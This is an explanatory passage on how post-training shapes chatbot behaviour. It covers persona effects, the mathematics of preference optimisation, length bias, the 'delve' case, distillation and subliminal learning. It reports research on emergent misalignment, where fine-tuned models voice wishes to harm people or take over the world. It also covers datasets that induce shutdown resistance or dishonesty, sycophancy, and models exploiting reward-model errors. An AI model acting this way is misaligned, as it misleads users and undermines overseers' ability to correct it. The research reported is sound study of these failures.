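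The effect is similar to updating a belief about who is speaking. Suppose the possible speakers are a conscientious programmer, $C$, and a malicious one, $M$. After a series of prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{examples})}{P(C \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(C)} \prod_i \frac{p_M(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_C(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against the malicious programmer. If he leaves a security hole in 50% of his programs and the conscientious one does so in 5%, each program with a hole multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer by 10. After six such programs, the odds are 100 to 1 in his favour. If the user had asked for a program with a security hole, perhaps for a class, both programmers would comply, so each ratio would be close to 1 and the odds would hardly change.

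Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, and the numbers are invented. But making one speaker more likely lowers the loss on all the examples at once, which may be an easier change than learning each answer separately.

Marks and colleagues also cite research that found a direction in chat models' activations corresponding to being an assistant. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional people. The assistant may also draw on fictional machines. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, and Claude's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded it.

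Some behaviour fits the account badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray one character and doing it badly. That may be true, but an account that can explain unlikely behaviour this way is difficult to test. They also say they don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the account covers.

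### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known evidence for the character account comes from an experiment, published in 2025, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions too, especially GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

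Training on secure code, one of two controls, didn't have this effect, so the effect wasn't simply a result of further training on code. The other control, training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, didn't have it either. The character account predicts both outcomes, because a helpful programmer would write secure code, and would also write insecure code for a student who needs an example.

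Later experiments found side effects unrelated to harm. Models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, and one gave the number of US states as 38. A person who uses such names probably lived in that period.

The model's activations also partly explain emergent misalignment. Researchers studying GPT-4o found a feature that became more active after such training and that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature made harmful answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model draw on characters it had already learned.

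Training data that looks ordinary can also have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial chatbot, to a dataset meant to teach business skills. Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 small datasets that each produce one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many of these datasets also affected models of other sizes and from other developers.

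In a test with 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers read examples and tried to predict the side effect. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. The test shows that people can read example answers and still misjudge what a model will learn from them. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with side effects, so the size of their collection can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data has them.

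### Other explanations, and the case against copying

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation for the insecure-code result, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training rather than giving it a new character. GPT-4o and the Qwen model had both gone through post-training that discourages harmful answers, so further training might have undone some of it.

Erosion can't easily explain the bird-name result, because safety training doesn't suppress acting as if it were the 19th century. An explanation based on erosion also has to account for why the educational prompts made a difference. Perhaps a chatbot already treats insecure code as an acceptable answer to a student, so training on it changes the weights less. Both processes may contribute to emergent misalignment.

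Ye and colleagues list other possible explanations for side effects. Some researchers attribute them to ordinary learning from patterns in the data, and others to the geometry of a model's internal representations. If a model represents two behaviours in similar ways, training that strengthens one may also strengthen the other, even if no recognisable kind of person shows both.

An experiment with numbers favours an explanation of this kind. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. A human reader would have no reason to attribute these numbers to a villain, so the character account can explain the result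 only if the numbers contain traces of the character that a model can detect.

None of these explanations fits a chatbot that looks up stored answers. The insecure-code examples contain nothing to copy when a user asks about something other than programming. The model may well take its threats from villains in its pretraining text, but that text was the same before fine-tuning, and the model rarely wrote like that until fine-tuning changed the kind of writer it imitated.

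The educational control is even harder to explain as copying. The model was trained on insecure code in both versions, so if it were copying stored answers, it would have had much the same material to copy. Only the requests differed, giving the code a different purpose, and this changed how the model answered questions about other subjects.

A model can even learn a behaviour from a description. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

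## How human ratings choose among the model's own answers

Raters choose between a chatbot's answers, which makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely, but they add no wording of their own. A fairly simple formula describes how far these choices can shift what the chatbot writes, and it explains why raters' weak preferences can become very noticeable in its output.

### From choices to scores

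A reward model turns choices between pairs of answers into a score for any single answer. Developers usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Rankings of several answers, like those from InstructGPT's contractors, can be split into pairs.

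If 60% of raters prefer a terse list of sights to a chatty one, the best-fitting difference in score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether every rater found the choice close or 60% strongly preferred the terse list and 40% strongly preferred the chatty one, so scores from this kind of reward model don't distinguish a weak preference from a real disagreement.

### Reweighting the answers

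The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the starting model's probabilities and $\pi$ for those of the model in training. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over answers from the model in training.

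This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this to a model with three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Old probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
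| New probability, $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| New probability, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| New probability, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Answer C was the rarest, but with a low enough $\beta$ the model writes it almost every time. An answer with an old probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its score, since zero times anything is zero. But language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, and at $\beta = 0.1$, a score advantage of about 2.8 multiplies an answer's odds by a trillion.

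By the same arithmetic, the 60% preference for terse lists multiplies the odds of a terse list by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that used to write terse and chatty lists equally often would now write terse ones 98% of the time, making its answers far more uniform than the raters' opinions.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Reinforcement learning works from a sample of the model's answers, because there are too many possible answers to list them all and adjust each one's probability. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in that sample, so training can make it common only by reinforcing similar answers that do appear. Because all answers depend on the same weights, a preference that raters showed on travel questions may also affect answers to medical ones.

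The scores are also only estimates. On one set of human choices discussed below, a reward model agreed with the raters 61.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Perfect agreement shouldn't be expected, because raters disagree with each other. Still, a model trained hard against such scores can learn to exploit their errors. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists this as one of the method's problems, along with unstable training. Another problem is lost calibration. When a base model gives many answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are often correct, but this may no longer hold after reinforcement learning. That is to be expected from the formula, because the new probabilities also depend on what raters liked.

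Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, aims at the same target. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that it expresses the score in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

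$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls only to 0.63, because the new probabilities imply that raters would choose the preferred answer 53% of the time. If they chose it more often than that, training keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

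The two methods agree only if raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the data covers the possible answers well, but developers usually have a fixed collection of answer pairs. The loss also depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers, so it can decrease while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater has seen.

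### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined what changes in a model's answers when training raises their scores. They started from fine-tuned versions of Meta's first LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, and trained them by reinforcement learning on three collections of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one worse.

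| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into groups of similar length and measuring how much the score rose within each group. For WebGPT, it hardly rose. The 2% figure is shaky because the old and new answers overlapped little in length, but a second run with a stronger penalty for drift still gave only 15%.

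The raters for the WebGPT data preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. The reward model trained on their ratings favored length much more strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 between length and score among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how reward models learn. Most preferences are hard to predict, and in most of the few that the reward model learns to predict confidently, the longer answer won.

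The researchers also tried a reward based only on length, with a target of 156 tokens, on the WebGPT questions. The resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. OpenAI models judged these comparisons in place of humans and may have favoured long answers themselves. But such a preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer still. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out padding and repetition, so the model could lengthen its answers only by adding detail, which sometimes makes an answer better.

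This wordiness can sometimes be avoided. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer answers had no advantage, the trained model wrote shorter answers than it had at the start, and in 57% of comparisons judges preferred them to the standard model's answers. The same method failed on the WebGPT data, where the reward model did little better than guessing once it couldn't use length.

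### Agreement with the user

People who rate answers may also reward a chatbot for telling them they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five chatbots of the time were sycophantic. In one test, when the researchers replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

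To find out whether ratings were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the human choices from those labels. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that people would prefer an answer, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

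An edge of that size could still matter a lot under the reweighting formula. If the agreeable answer wins 56% of the time, its odds rise about elevenfold at $\beta = 0.1$.

Sharma and colleagues got less clear-cut results when they optimised answers against a real reward model, the one behind Claude 2, which was trained on a mixture of human and model judgements. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, such as praising an argument more warmly if the user claimed to like it. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining or the example answers must have contributed. When the researchers instead had a model write up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became rarer.

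The researchers also tested how a reward model and crowd workers judged answers about 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose wrongly 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from being persuaded by a good argument rather than from enjoying agreement.

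Users who rate their own conversations have a more direct reason to reward flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case is good evidence that ratings can cause sycophancy on a large scale, but outsiders can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

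Later research suggests that raters are less responsible for sycophancy than the 2023 results implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with fine-tuning examples, using a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to sycophancy. Both kinds of data leaned toward sycophancy, but Olmo 3 was the only model tested whose preference data leaned further than its fine-tuning examples. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning. Together, these findings suggest that ratings strengthen sycophancy that the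 model has mostly learned by imitation.

### Variety

Reweighting reduces variety whenever some answers score higher than others. Often that is the purpose, since it can make wrong answers less likely. Losing variety is more of a problem for stories, names or lists of sights, where many answers are equally good. If raters were indifferent between those answers, the formula would not change their probabilities.

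Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters, like people in general, tend to prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and report finding it in preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that raters tend to choose the answer a base model rates as more probable, even when the answers are equally correct.

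We can put this taste into the formula. Suppose that all answers are equally good, but that raters add a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for familiarity. The solution becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same form as lowering the temperature. With $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 change to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, as they would at a temperature of 0.5. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, the probability of the most common answer rises to 0.98. Neither a perfect reward model nor more raters with the same taste would prevent this, because the rewards would still reflect that taste.

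*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar kinds of input but wrote much less varied answers. A later experiment by Liu, described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety, but that the preference stage, which used direct preference optimisation, then reduced it. After that stage, for 40–79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, the answers all meant the same thing. This may be an improvement for a factual question if the remaining answer is right.

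The pattern isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research in which some families of models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, and notes that a model's answers can also be more varied than the human ones they are meant to match. Some of the lost variety also seems recoverable. Zhang and colleagues get more varied answers from a finished chatbot by asking for several answers and their probabilities, so the alternatives are evidently still in the model's weights.

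### The "delve" case

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, certain words became much more common in scientific writing. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. A popular explanation, which Alex Hern put forward in the *Guardian* in April 2024, is that AI companies hire raters in African countries, that "delve" is more common in the English of places such as Nigeria, and that chatbots picked up the word from these raters' dialect.

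The formula allows for this only if raters preferred answers that contained the word. They can't have taught the model the word, which it already knew from pretraining.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become more common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT overused, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores". They searched samples of English from different countries and found no variety in which these words were especially frequent. This is weak evidence against the dialect explanation, because most of the samples contain about a million words each, and all forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words in the PubMed abstracts of 2020. A sample of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between countries.

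They also asked 201 people in India to choose from pairs of abstracts for the same paper, where one abstract contained at least three of the words and the other contained none. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. The researchers acknowledge that the pairs had another weakness, because ChatGPT had been told to use particular words whether or not they suited the paper.

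Juzek and Ward used a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts, then counted words to find which ones the chat version used more. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The chat version then wrote hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, and the researchers paired abstracts of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. This time 90% of the 400 participants came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers discarded careless answers, which left about half the possible total. The abstracts with more of the favoured words won 52.4% of the 4,039 remaining comparisons.

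That preference is small but statistically significant, and training amplifies small preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would multiply the odds of the wordier style over the plainer one by about 2.6. This seems too little to explain an 80-fold increase in "nuanced". Participants also chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", so training on their choices would have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward think the word may have become conspicuous, as "delve" had.

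There is decent evidence that post-training increases the use of such words, and some evidence that raters like a few of them. The claim about African English remains a conjecture. The 2025 experiment deliberately excluded "delve" and the other best-known AI words, and it had no British or American participants for comparison, so it can't show that African raters like this vocabulary more than other raters do. The Llama comparison can't separate the effect of ratings from that of example answers, because the chat version was trained with both.

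It isn't clear that many of ChatGPT's raters were African. Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans were the largest groups among the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey. The Kenyan workers in a 2023 report by *Time* labelled toxic text for OpenAI to filter, which is a different job from choosing the better of two answers. Juzek and Ward suggest explanations that don't depend on dialect. Raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already growing more common. Underpaid raters in a hurry may also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer.

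### Whose opinions a chatbot expresses

Ratings might also affect the opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys with those of different groups of Americans. The base models answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes.

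The tuned models also left out the disagreement within those groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, which no large group of people would. This fits reweighting, which can turn a majority of 60% into 98%. The raters need not have judged answers about Biden for this to happen. They mostly compared answers to ordinary requests, and the model may have picked up political views along with the helpful, educated manner they preferred, as in the character account of fine-tuning.

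Researchers who use chatbots in place of survey respondents still face the same problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts whose options should come up equally often, models chose the same option more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the other, so raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,000 to 1. The models could describe the correct spread of answers when asked. A chatbot may therefore describe opinion as divided and still give the same opinion every time.

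Chatbots also misrepresent people's tastes, erring toward enthusiasm as a friendly assistant might be expected to. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compares real answers to a US survey about music with those of simulated respondents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek overstated how many people like a genre for 10, 13 and 14 of the 17 genres respectively. OpenAI's model overstated the share who liked folk music by 64 percentage points. Raters who reward enthusiasm could have caused this, but so could cheerful example answers, and we can't tell which by comparing finished chatbots.

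## Training on answers written by models and graded by tests

Contractors wrote InstructGPT's example answers and ranked its outputs. Models and automatic checks now do much of this writing and grading, as in Olmo 3's training. People still influence the result, but more by setting problems and standards than by writing answers.

### Written principles in place of ratings

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed in *Constitutional AI* how a model could do some of the raters' work. They wanted to train a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without having people rate answers for harm.

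The researchers began with a model they had trained on human ratings of helpfulness alone. They gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model identify what was harmful about its answer and rewrite it. In the new version, the model advised against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this step several times, each time with a random principle from a list of about ten, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.

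The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human ratings of helpfulness to train a reward model, which they used for reinforcement learning. Crowd workers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human ratings of harm.

Anthropic's previous chatbot often refused to answer controversial questions, because crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The chatbot trained with this method explained its objections instead.

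Bai and colleagues admit they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way. In the wifi example, they instruct the model to remove anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" but don't define these words, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about them, mostly from human writing.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It is much longer than a list of principles and gives reasons for the behaviour it prescribes. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. If this works as intended, Claude's manner depends more on the few people who wrote the constitution than on the average judgement of many contractors.

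### Example answers from other models

Training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. The procedure is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model writes the example answers instead of a contractor.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. At one stage, the company fine-tuned the model on 804,745 examples.

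| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

These examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 8,000 times as many as in InstructGPT's demonstrations. An earlier version of R1 wrote about 600,000 of the examples. It produced several answers to each question, and the developers kept only the correct ones. Where simple rules couldn't be used to check an answer, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with a reference answer.

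The remaining 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. Many come from the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. According to the company's report on V3, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers to such requests and people checked them. Models therefore wrote at least three-quarters of R1's example answers. The share that people wrote from scratch is unknown but probably small.

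Model-written text also reached R1 in a way its developers hadn't planned. They say they put no synthetic data into the pretraining text, but that some of its web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those answers.

Distillation can pass on more than style. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT conversations, and those models picked up ChatGPT's layout and tone but little of its knowledge. But R1's answers include thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a smaller model trained on them can also learn how to reach a result. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way.

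### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even when a model's answers have been checked for mistakes, another model trained on them can learn things the checkers can't see. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no references to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses the cat, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The misaligned model described earlier, which learned from number sequences, is another example.

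Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student had started from the same or nearly identical base models, but mostly not when the base models differed. A student that only read the numbers in its prompt didn't pick up the trait, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about cats that any reader could decode. The researchers' explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to match the other's output on any subject tends to pull its weights toward the other's.

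Researchers have found the effect in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in small models from Alibaba and Google. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who train all of a model's weights. OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers studied open models instead.

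A trait that spreads this way does not have to come from anything a person wrote or rated for the student. Someone who searched the student's fine-tuning data for text about cats would find none.

### What contractors do now

AI companies hire far more contractors than the 40 or so who worked on InstructGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The average rate is $105 an hour, and a psychiatry expert can earn up to $350, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. At the average rate, $4 million pays for about 38,000 hours a day.

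Other contractors earn much less. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 American data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. This is another problem with the idea of an average contractor, because an average of the psychiatrist and a worker earning $15 an hour wouldn't describe either of them.

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 contractors for The Verge and *New York Magazine* in 2026. 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of his report, describes a project in which hundreds of people made up questions for a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Other contractors grade answers against rubrics, or explain, in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud, how they reached an ideal answer. Some write "stumpers", requests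 that the current model can't handle.

So contractors still research questions and write answers, as Karpathy describes, but a rubric affects the chatbot differently. Suppose a rubric for the Amsterdam question has five criteria, one of which is a warning that the Anne Frank House sells out early. The chatbot writes two lists. A judge, usually another model, finds that one meets four criteria and the other two, and scores them 0.8 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes lists like the first more likely. The contractor who wrote the rubric didn't write any of that list, and might not have written one as good, because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one.

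Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work that has no single correct answer, such as a legal brief. But a model can learn to exploit a judge's errors, just as it can exploit a reward model's. DeepSeek had this problem with its reward models and used their scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

In some mathematics projects, a person and a model write an answer together. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a mathematician, who wrote problems for a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Each problem had to have a single final answer. The model received that answer and tried to work out the steps leading to it. The friend marked the first wrong line and wrote a correct one, and the model continued from there. A complete solution usually took up to three or four corrections, so the model wrote all but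 a few crucial lines.

Data labelled as human-written, or even expert-written, can also include chatbot text, because some contractors secretly use chatbots and checks don't always catch them. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. That was one small task on one platform, and data companies now forbid the practice and monitor contractors' screens. Dzieza still found a retail expert who turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to make her stumpers harder, after her time limit per task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She then asked another chatbot whether the result read like AI and, if it did, had it rewrite the text to seem more human.

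### One problem, sixteen attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant method for training reasoning models after pretraining.

Take the problem "For which positive whole number $n$ is $n^4 + 289$ a perfect square?" The answer key says 12. DeepSeek's procedure has the model write 16 solutions, each with its working and a final answer. As in Olmo 3's training, a program gives each final answer a reward of 1 or 0 without looking at the working, and the software subtracts the group's average from each reward. DeepSeek also divides by the standard deviation, which gives each solution's advantage:

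$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Training then makes every token of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each update keeps any one batch from changing the model too much.

| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
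|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare correct solution has a large effect on training. If only one solution in 16 factors $m^2 - n^4 = 289$ into $(m-n^2)(m+n^2) = 289$ and so reaches the correct answer, $n = 12$, training strongly favours that line of working. It would also favour a solution that reached 12 by a lucky guess, because the program checks only the final answer. For the same reason, a solution with the right idea but a mistake in the last line counts as wrong.

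If all 16 solutions fail, they all get the same reward, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### A model trained without example answers

To test how far this method could go, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with no fine-tuning on example answers. They called the result R1-Zero. They prompted it to reason before answering and gave it an additional reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but they didn't otherwise tell it how to reason. It wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions in each step.

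The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average of the human participants. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

The solutions also grew much longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model checked its own steps and tried other approaches more often. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. In the middle of an algebra problem, one version wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started going through its steps again.

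No contractor had shown the model how to do this, so the contractor account can't explain it. But Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that the base model could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. People on mathematics forums write "wait" when they spot a mistake, and people also use the phrase "aha moment". Several later studies concluded that base models already check and correct themselves at times. If so, training mainly made this habit more frequent.

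R1-Zero was also awkward to use as an assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 83.3% for the finished R1. Its training had rewarded only correct results and the required format, and the model had improved little in other ways.

### Counting problems instead of correct answers

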